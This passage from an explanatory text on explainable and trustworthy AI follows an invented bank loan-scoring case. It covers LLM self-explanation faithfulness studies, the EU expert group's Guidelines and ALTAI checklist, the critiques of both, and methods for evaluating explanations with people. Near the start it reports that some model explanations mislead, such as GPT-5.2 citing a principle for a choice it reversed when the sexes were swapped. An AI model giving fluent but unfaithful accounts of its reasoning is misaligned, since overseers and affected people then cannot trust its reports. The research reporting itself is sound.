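The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model would judge, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

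(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation would have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, scored between 11 and 37 percent. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to carry some information that only it has. But between 5 and 15 percent of these explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

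Results on financial data are worse, though from much weaker models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licenses, and say whether each input would push the prediction up, down or neither way. On average, the answers matched the models' SHAP values between 25 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The question was about each input's effect on the task, not how the model itself used the input, so the wording may explain some of the mismatch. SHAP is also an imperfect standard for the reasons above.

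Many researchers have nonetheless relied on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In about 22 percent of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central part of the method or safety argument depended on chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) is more careful and treats a model's reasons as claims that someone still has to check. An officer could do a version of this check. If the model gives the applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal, the officer can lower the debts in the file, ask again and see whether the advice changes. Because a language model can give different answers and reasons for the same file, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the officer would have to run both versions several times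 and compare how often each leads to a refusal.

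## What does the EU's expert group require of trustworthy AI?

Even if the bank's officers could check the reasons behind every score, the bank would still have to decide what else the system needs to deserve trust. The European Union's best-known answer comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society whom the European Commission brought together in June 2018. The group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it had to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, and the Commission published them as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

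The Guidelines are voluntary. The group wanted to protect people's rights and to get Europeans to use more AI, which it thought they would do only if they could trust the technology.

### From principles to requirements

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. All three are necessary, and none is enough by itself. A system can obey the law and still be unethical, and a well-meant system can do harm if its builders lack skill. The group left legality mostly to existing law and wrote about the other two.

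The requirements are based on four principles. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers harm to mental health and calls for special care with vulnerable people. Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different groups and whether a person can contest a decision. Explicability means that an organization is open about its system's capabilities and purpose and can explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect.

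The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had two components, five principles and ten requirements, and drew more than 500 comments. In the final version, the group made legality a separate component and dropped beneficence, the principle of doing good. It also reduced the ten requirements to six by merging pairs such as robustness and safety, then added a seventh on society and the environment. The table applies all seven requirements to the invented loan case.

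| Requirement | What it asks for | For the bank's loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system and intervene | The officer understands the score well enough to overrule it, and has the authority to do so |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security against attack, a fallback plan, and accurate, reliable, reproducible results | The same application always gets the same score, and officers can assess loans by hand if the system fails |
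| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, data of good quality, and rules on who may see them | Only staff who need the applicant's payment history can open it, and the bank checks it for errors |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability and communication | The bank can reconstruct how her score came about, explain it to her and tell her that software produced it |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, and a say for those affected | Her sex does not count against her, and a blind applicant can complete the form |
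| Societal and environmental well-being | Care for the environment, society and democracy | The bank considers the system's energy use, and whether its refusals cut off credit to a whole district |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, open handling of trade-offs, and redress | An auditor can inspect the system, and she can get a wrong refusal corrected |

The group considers all seven equally important, though it accepts that they can conflict and that their weight depends on the setting.

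### Transparency

For traceability, an organization should document where its data came from, how people labeled them, which algorithm it used and what the system decided. If the bank's refusal of the applicant turns out to be wrong, the bank can then find out whether someone entered a late payment by mistake or the model handled correct data badly. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so even the bank's network, which gives no explanations, could be fully traceable.

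The group uses "explainability" to cover more than the model. When a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it reaches decisions. The explanation should be prompt and fit the listener's expertise, so the applicant and a banking regulator would get different ones. The group also wants organizations to explain how much the system influences their decisions, why they designed it as they did and why they use it. A chart of feature attributions would not answer these questions. The applicant might reasonably ask how often officers approve anyone whose score is above 25 percent, which can't be learned from the model.

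The group sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so a bank whose network writes fluent but false reasons could believe it had met the requirement.

Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. For example, the officer should know how often the system is wrong and that the bank has tested it only on recent loans.

The expert group stresses explanation in the Guidelines but acknowledges that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these black boxes, it accepts other measures, such as traceability, audits and openness about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the setting and on how serious a mistake would be. The group contrasts poor shopping recommendations with a system that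 helps decide whether to release a prisoner on parole.

A loan refusal is closer to the parole case, since it can decide whether someone starts a business or keeps a home. The applicant could therefore cite one passage to demand an explanation, and the bank could cite another to reply that its network's decisions cannot be explained. Probably the best reading is that the bank owes her as much explanation as current methods can provide and must make up for the rest with stricter testing and audits. Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group for their article *No red lines*. They remark that the text does not make clear how organizations should explain such systems while researchers are still looking for a good method. One member, Sabine Theresia Köszegi, told them that the work had above all shown that more research is needed.

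The group also assumes that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and that making it more accurate may reduce its explainability. It doesn't estimate how large these losses are. Under accountability, it asks organizations to acknowledge such trade-offs openly and to judge them by the risk to people's rights. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on data like loan files, so a bank that cites the trade-off as its reason for keeping a black-box model should have measured how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

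### Human agency and oversight

Agency means that the people who use a system or are subject to it should have the knowledge and tools to understand it reasonably well and, where possible, to challenge it. Before building a system that could interfere with fundamental rights, an organization should assess that risk.

The group describes three forms of oversight:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. The loan officer who approves or refuses each application has this role.
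- With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor how it runs. The bank's statisticians, who repeat their tests every quarter, do this.
- With a *human in command*, someone oversees the system's wider effects and decides when to use it at all. The bank's directors might rule that officers must assess self-employed applicants without a score.

The group says that in many cases it is neither possible nor desirable for people to intervene in every decision. But the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance it wants. By this standard, a decision-support system starts with an advantage because a person makes each decision. That helps only if the officer sometimes catches a wrong score. An officer who has four minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score in writing formally makes the decision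 but may add very little oversight.

### The assessment list

The Guidelines came with a trial list of questions that organizations could ask themselves. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the final version on 17 July 2020. The group reports on the tool's website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, that it shortened the list, removed many adjectives that were open to interpretation and separated legal obligations from recommendations.

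ALTAI has one section for each requirement. Under traceability, the organization has to say whether it can trace which data the system used for a particular decision. Under explainability, it has to say whether it explained the system's decisions to users and keeps surveying them to find out if they understand. Under human agency, it has to consider whether users might rely on the system too much and whether it has procedures to prevent this.

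The bank could answer the traceability question by looking up a few old cases. The explainability questions are too easy to satisfy, because officers who read fluent but false reasons would probably report that they understood them. A survey would be of little use for the question about overreliance (following advice that is wrong), because the bank would need to know what officers did when the score was wrong. It can learn that only from an experiment or from how the loans turned out. Later sections cover such experiments.

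The 2019 trial version also included a question about whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the task. A bank that took this question seriously would have had to try a scorecard or an additive model before buying a neural network. The explainability questions in the final version cover only what the organization explains to users and whether users understand it.

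Nobody outside the organization checks the answers. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the tool's results and recommendations are confidential, and the group accepts no liability for how anyone uses them. This may encourage honest answers, since a bank can admit a weakness without making it public. But the loan applicant won't learn what the bank found, or whether it completed the list.

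### An explained system can still fail

Explainability is one of three parts of transparency, which is one of the expert group's seven requirements. On ALTAI's website it is one of about twenty topics. Suppose a bank's system gives every applicant an accurate counterfactual explanation. One applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had one late payment instead of three. She can prove that two of the three belong to someone else with the same name. If the bank has no procedure for correcting records, the system has failed on data quality and redress, even though its explanation was clear and faithful.

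The explanation was still useful, because without it she might never have found the mistake. Explanations can support several other requirements in this way, including fairness and accountability. But someone has to be able to act on what the explanation reveals, and most of the other requirements are meant to ensure that.

### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped to write the Guidelines and is one of their sharpest critics. Klöver and Fanta report that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition and covert AI systems. Members from industry then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable"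 appears in the final text. In slides for the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) noted that no non-negotiable red lines were left. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the expert group's 52 seats, and only four members were experts in ethics.

Metzinger calls this ethics washing. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he accuses companies of cultivating ethical debates to stall real regulation. In an op-ed, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he says the Guidelines are deliberately vague and gloss over the problem of explainability with rhetoric. The Guidelines' passage on black boxes gives some support to his complaint about explainability.

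The evidence that industry weakened the text is fairly good, although it comes mainly from members who lost the argument. The head of Digitaleurope, the lobby association they blamed most, declined to comment. There is less evidence of a plan to delay legislation. The group did suspend its discussion of laws in November 2018, but because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time.

Some facts count against Metzinger's charge. The group kept the position that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off, so the text is less negotiable than he suggests. Klöver and Fanta, who are critical of the process, call the result "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. Metzinger himself considered it the best document on the subject in the world. Binding law also followed in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act, which bans some practices outright, including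 certain kinds of social scoring. In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025), who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, defends the process behind it as legitimate. Still, the Act might have come sooner, or been stricter, without the Guidelines.

A year later, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They still welcomed the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness, and objected mainly to how little the EU had committed itself to.

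### Can a machine be trustworthy?

In his op-ed, Metzinger also calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. He argues that an untrustworthy company with a robust AI system can behave badly more effectively.

Ryan (2020) bases the philosophical argument in *In AI We Trust* on the difference between trust and reliance. On the accounts that Ryan accepts, trust involves confidence in the other party's competence and also an expectation about its motives, either that it means well or that it takes its obligations seriously. A loan officer can be confident in a score and believe it competent, but the score has no motives. If the officer only calculates that the score will be right, Ryan calls that reliance. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the people who build and use them.

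One defence of the term is that the group applies "trustworthy" to all the people and processes involved in a system, as well as to the technology. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for use during childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but similarly treats "trustworthy technology" as an indirect way of talking about the people who make and run it. *Trust in Medical AI* separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, but argues that the two share a core of reliance, risk and ethical principles.

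Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the stronger claim that an AI system can itself be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfill one's obligations, and goodwill is not necessary. A system's obligations come from its functions, which are what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. This account makes sense of calling a system trustworthy, but whether a system qualifies seems to depend heavily on whose purposes count. If a lender designed a score only to protect its profits, the score might fulfill its function perfectly and still treat applicants badly.

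Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, sympathizes with the objection but expects the term to stay because governments and companies already use it widely. Freiman thinks philosophers would do better to study who holds power over these systems and why some people distrust them. The term matters little to the loan applicant as long as a named person has to answer for a wrong refusal. But it could harm her if the bank bought a system sold as "trustworthy AI" and concluded that its own duties ended with the purchase.

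### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that EU policymakers came to treat a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and they object to this. They trace this view to the Guidelines, where the group wants developers to prevent "unacceptable harm" and the trial list of questions mentions "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act then made acceptability central. It would ban systems with unacceptable risks and allow high-risk systems onto the market after an assessment, which developers could often carry out themselves.

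Laux and colleagues see two main problems with this. First, whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, and the proposal left it largely to technical experts and to companies that want to sell the system. A vendor may accept a model that wrongly flags one good borrower in twenty, but applicants might not, and the proposal defined no role for the people a system makes decisions about. Second, trustworthiness has to be maintained. A bank can lose it after the assessment if the economy changes or the bank stops answering complaints, so Laux and colleagues consider it futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it reaches the market.

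Their argument concerns public institutions, where people often have to deal with the system. It applies less fully to a bank, because an applicant can try another lender, though this helps little if all the lenders use similar models. It is also a better criticism of the 2021 proposal than of the Guidelines, because the group's draft had already described assessment as continuous throughout a system's life and warned against box-ticking.

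*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* gives a more favorable reading of the Act. A person who relies on a certified system also relies on the provider that vouched for it and the regulators who supervise the certification. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the EU confuses trust with mere reliance, but it doesn't settle who should decide how many good borrowers a bank may wrongly refuse. The Guidelines advise but do not require organizations to consult the people their systems affect, so the bank could put that question to its applicants.

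## When is an explanation needed, and how can its quality be tested?

The EU's expert group wanted organizations to explain decisions that significantly affect people, but it did not say how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Two years earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had proposed a way to test explanations in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They describe when a system needs an explanation and three levels at which researchers can test one.

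Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then worked on making such models more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim granted that these judgments were often sensible. But researchers can't settle by intuition whether a model that uses five inputs is easier to understand than one that compares an applicant with five past borrowers, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of explanation.

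### When a system needs no explanation

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if long study and real use have validated it, even if it is imperfect. An ad server meets the first condition because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. Errors in an aircraft collision-avoidance system can kill people, so it has to meet the second.

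The bank's well-tested but unexplained network comes closer to the second condition than most systems, though the bank has tested it only on recent loans. The systems in Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples all produce their output without human intervention, but a loan officer has to combine the score with other information, such as the applicant's new job. Good evidence that the score is accurate does not show that officers can combine it sensibly with what they know. The conditions also leave out the applicant, who may want reasons for a refusal even from a system that is nearly always right.

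### Incompleteness

For all other systems, Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, a gap between what people want from a system and its written objective. Developers can't train or test a system for a requirement that nobody has specified. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can at least check whether the reasoning looks sound. Explanation matters less where people have written the requirement down. Researchers on privacy and fairness, for instance, have made progress with formal definitions that don't involve interpretability.

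Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because it produces an error whose size nobody has worked out. Engineers who estimate a missile's location from several sensors can calculate how unsure they are of the answer. The applicant's 31 percent risk of default is uncertain in the same way. If the model is well calibrated, about 31 in 100 applicants like her will default, and the bank can allow for that in its interest rates. But suppose the bank objects to penalizing people for their neighbors' defaults and never built that objection into the system. The system is then incomplete, and more data would not help, because it would only learn the neighborhood penalty more precisely.

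The distinction is less clear for the applicant's new job. Doshi-Velez and Kim count limited sensors as a source of uncertainty, and a form without a field for future jobs is a kind of limited sensor. But they also list incompletely specified inputs as a type of incompleteness. Across the bank's whole portfolio, the missing field probably just makes predictions less precise. An officer who has heard about the job, however, knows what information is missing but can't tell from the score how to account for it.

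They describe five scenarios in which incompleteness arises:

- *Scientific understanding.* The goal is knowledge, and nobody can fully specify in advance what that would consist of. A bank's economists who want to know why people default are in this position.
- *Safety.* Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing the whole system is almost never possible.
- *Ethics.* People's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or they may not have thought of a particular bias. Developers did not set out to build gender bias into word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The bias was in the data, and people noticed it only afterwards.
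- *Mismatched objectives.* The system optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might recommend the best treatment for cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it.
- *Multi-objective trade-offs.* Two well-defined goals compete, such as privacy and accurate prediction, and nobody knows exactly how much of one they must give up for the other. People may have to decide case by case.

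Explanations suit some of these scenarios better than others. In the pneumonia project, reading the asthma rule exposed a mismatched objective, because the model predicted deaths under usual care rather than the danger patients would face without it. An explanation of one applicant's score would reveal much less about a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The bank would learn more by retraining the model without the sensitive data and measuring the loss in accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as only one way to make such gaps visible.

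### Three levels of evaluation

In **application-grounded evaluation**, researchers give the explanation to its intended users in their actual work and measure whether the work improves, for example through better detection of errors or less discrimination. Experts may also do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider application-grounded evaluation the strongest evidence, and want researchers to include explanations written by people as a baseline.

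For the loan system, the bank could ask 60 officers to decide on past applications, at their usual pace of four minutes per file. The files would be split into four sets: one with no score, one with only a score, one with a score and an explanation, and one with a score and a note from an experienced colleague. The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between the second and third sets. Comparing only the first and third would measure the combined effect of the score and the explanation. The bank would measure the money lost through bad decisions and how often officers overruled the system when it was wrong. A weakness of this test is that the files would include few of the applicants the bank usually refuses, which is hard to avoid because the bank knows how loans turned out only if it granted them.

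**Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and simplified tasks. The participants can be members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than loan officers. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tests:

- *Forced choice.* Participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
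- *Forward simulation.* Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- *Counterfactual simulation.* Participants see an input, an explanation and an output, and say what would have to change to produce a different output.

The bank could recruit 300 people online and show them invented applicants described by six details. In forward simulation, participants would say whether the system puts an applicant above the 25 percent limit. In counterfactual simulation, they would say what could bring her below it. The bank would have to make sure the explanations don't give away the answers. The feature attribution for the applicant adds up to 31 percent, so participants could get the score by adding up the numbers. The counterfactual explanation shows that one late payment instead of three would have brought her below the limit.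 Each type of explanation therefore has an unfair advantage in one of the tests, unless participants study explanations for some applicants and then answer questions about others without explanations that reveal the answer.

**Functionally-grounded evaluation** needs no human participants. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality and measure it by computer. The bank could run two explanation methods on 10,000 old applications and count how many inputs each explanation mentions, assuming that shorter explanations are better. It could also test faithfulness by replacing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with average values. If the ranking is right, the score should change a lot. This takes an afternoon, but the result means little unless the property matters to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend this level mainly for types of model that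 experiments with people have already validated. They also accept it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

Their main rule is that the claim should match the test. A vendor can prove on a computer alone that a new algorithm produces shorter scorecards, but would have to test it with loan officers to prove that they will make better loans.

### A map of tasks and methods

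Testing every explanation method on every task would be very expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim want a way to generalize from the tests people run. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell records how well people did that task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

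Software could then look for patterns in the matrix, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like. A standard technique, matrix factorization, gives each task *i* a short list of numbers *uᵢ* and each method *j* a list *vⱼ*, chosen so that multiplying them reproduces the known cells:

performance(*i*, *j*) ≈ *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*

Suppose the software assigns (0.9, 0.1) to loan decisions, (0.1, 0.9) to a search for discrimination, and (0.8, 0.2) to counterfactual explanations. The predicted performance of counterfactuals is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for loan decisions and 0.26 for the search, even if nobody has tried either combination. The software does not label the two numbers in each pair. Researchers would have to guess what they represent, perhaps that the first relates to single cases and the second to general patterns, and then test the guess in cheaper experiments.

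Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several factors that might make tasks alike. One is whether the person needs a global or a local explanation. Another is which part of the problem is incomplete, and how severely. Someone curious about self-driving cars needs a different explanation from an engineer checking a fixed list of situations in which the car might leave the road. Time may matter too, since a nurse at a bedside has seconds or minutes and a scientist may have days. Another factor is expertise, because experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. By these criteria, a loan officer with four minutes per file may have more in common with a content moderator than with the bank's auditor, who looks for discrimination across thousands of files.

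Doshi-Velez and Kim's guesses about methods concern what they call cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk could be a raw input, such as a payment date, or something with more meaning, such as "unreliable payer". It could also be a whole past case, which holds far more information than one input. The number of chunks probably matters, and so does their arrangement, because grouping them into rules or hierarchies limits how much a person must take in at once. They also ask whether people find some ways of combining chunks more natural than others, and how well people understand statements of uncertainty.

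Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework changed little as they revised it. The text of their first version, the *Roadmap*, is almost the same as that of the revised version, which mainly adds a new title and a diagram of the three levels. They then turned the paper into a chapter for *Explainable and interpretable models in computer vision and machine learning*, edited by Escalante, Escalera and colleagues (2018). The chapter replaces the paper's section "Open Problems in the Science of Interpretability, Theory and Practice" with one called "Considerations for Generalization". The chapter's title also mentions generalization, which suggests that they had come to see the transfer of results between tasks as the central difficulty.

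### How often do researchers test with people?

Functional tests depend on earlier experiments with people, and such experiments are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, had tested their method with people. Another 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

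The true share is almost certainly higher. The second search did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment, so it would have missed any paper that used only that term. The total also includes papers that did not need an experiment, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would include a test with people. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, of which one in five included one. That is probably a better estimate for prominent research on new methods.

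Some of the experiments were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of doctors or pilots, and many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one. Those opinions don't show that the participants understood the system.

### Do easy tasks predict real decisions?

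Doshi-Velez and Kim knew that the three levels would be useful together only if results at one predicted results at another, and they listed the links between levels as open problems. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of the link between simplified tasks and real decisions.

In one study, people saw photographs of 24 meals and used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a task called forward simulation. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both types of explanation.

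| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62% of people) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

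People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Their preferences also didn't match their performance in the second task, where they trusted ingredient lists more but caught more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar meals. A bank that relied on forced choice could therefore pick the explanation that makes its officers worse at noticing bad scores.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is effort, because people who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, while people who only have to judge a meal can ignore it. A follow-up fits this idea, since 8 of 11 people who judged meals while thinking aloud preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention.

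The case against simplified tasks is slightly weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both experiments, neither explanation led to better overall accuracy than the other. However, the prediction task missed the difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes, which matters most in decision support because the officer is there partly to catch them. The "real" task was also fairly artificial. The participants were members of the public judging photographs with a simulated AI, so a strict reader of Doshi-Velez and Kim might call both experiments human-grounded. But if results don't carry over between two tasks this similar, there is little reason to expect them to carry over from an online quiz to a bank.

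### Do computer measurements predict understanding?

Faithfulness is one of the properties researchers most often measure by computer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects how well people understand a system. They showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each curve behind the AI's decision. Participants weren't told that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other. The curves had similar peaks and valleys elsewhere, so only the highlighting showed which one mattered.

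Because Baer and colleagues had invented both the curves and the AI, they could control how much of the highlighting fell in the right place. Each participant practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. With fully correct highlighting, participants got 69 percent right on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The average was 62.5 percent when 85 percent of the highlighting was correct, 54 percent when 70 percent was correct, and 52.5 percent when 55 percent was correct.

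A less faithful explanation can leave people with almost no understanding, but once the highlighting was only 70 percent correct, making it worse had no clear further effect. The difference between 85 and 100 percent was too uncertain to interpret, even though Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much. Users may therefore not notice any benefit from the slightly higher faithfulness score that a vendor advertises.

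Even when the explanations were perfectly faithful, with all the highlighting correct, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, and many of the others did little better than guess. Only 12 of the 23 could correctly describe the pattern. Asking people whether they understood was even less informative. At 70 percent correctness, where average performance was close to guessing, 40 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent when the highlighting was perfect. The user surveys in the EU expert group's assessment list could easily give the same false reassurance.

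The experiment tested one kind of explanation for one very simple rule, and it had no group without explanations. It also measured understanding by forward simulation, so it links the functional level only to the human-grounded level.

Researchers often measure how few details a counterfactual explanation changes, how small the changes are and how closely the changed case resembles real ones. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such measurements with ratings from 167 people, who judged 85 explanations about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail.

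Across all the explanations, only one measurement had a significant correlation with the combined rating, a modest 0.31. The other correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The results also depended on the topic. One measurement, of how independent the changed details are of each other, correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven measurements, but adding more measurements did not reliably help and often made the predictions worse.

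With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so weaker ones may exist. It also compared the measurements with people's opinions, which did not predict good decisions in the meal experiment, so a counterfactual that people find unsatisfying might still help them catch a mistake. The findings still rule out the assumption that a good score on these measurements means users will like the explanation.

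### Simulated users

The most promising attempt to connect the levels replaces the participants with software. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a machine learning model to do the task that people would do in an experiment, using the same information. For the loan system, this would work as follows:

1. Choose a question, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if her income rose.
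2. Collect many examples, each with an applicant's details, her score, one type of explanation and the correct answer.
3. Train a model on most of the examples, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this for each type of explanation, and compare the results.

If even a trained model can't answer the question from an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer, and the bank can avoid the cost of testing it on people. Chen and colleagues tested the method on forward simulation, on counterfactual questions like this one and on finding errors in a model's training data. When the software was significantly more accurate with one explanation than with another, people's accuracy showed a similar gap.

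This is better evidence than a general score for faithfulness or brevity, because it concerns a particular task. But it shows only whether the explanation contains the information needed for that task. The software doesn't get tired, skip the explanation or trust the score too much, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out such human factors. They intend the method to help researchers choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests. In the experiment with the curves, fully correct highlighting contained what people needed for most of the answers, but more than half of the people didn't use it well.

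### Realistic tests can mislead too

Testing explanations on real experts does not guarantee a reliable answer. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested them on professional fraud analysts, who review online purchases when a model is unsure about them, and reported that explanations improved accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same analysts and a more realistic design, and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

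Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several details of the earlier study. In that study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, while the real share among reviewed purchases was 15 percent. The analysts could only accept or reject a purchase, but in their normal work they can also pass it to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored this option. They also used 500 purchases for each condition instead of 200 or 300, and added conditions with random and irrelevant explanations. If these help as much as real explanations, the benefit can't come from the explanations' content.

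The most instructive change was in how they scored decisions. Accuracy treats every mistake as equal, but the shop cares about money. They calculated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes lost. Blocking an honest purchase of value *v* costs

(*β* + *δλ*) × *v*

where *β* is the chance of losing the sale, *δ* is the chance of losing the customer, and *λ* is the customer's future value as a multiple of this purchase. Letting a fraud through costs *α* × *v*. With invented values of *β* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.2, *λ* = 2 and *α* = 3, blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $90 and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. An explanation that made analysts approve more purchases could raise their accuracy and still lose the shop money.

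Because so many details changed at once, the comparison does not show which of them reversed the result. The bank would face the same choices in its own study. A default on a €20,000 loan usually costs the bank far more than the interest lost by refusing a good borrower, so a study that weighted the two mistakes equally could favor the wrong explanation. Neither amount includes the applicant's loss from a wrong refusal, and the bank would have to decide whether to count that too.

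## How are explanations supposed to help the person who decides?

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested whether explanations saved an online shop money, but explanations could also help a fraud analyst or loan officer in ways that such a test would not measure. People who favor explanations claim at least five separate benefits, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Five claims for explanations

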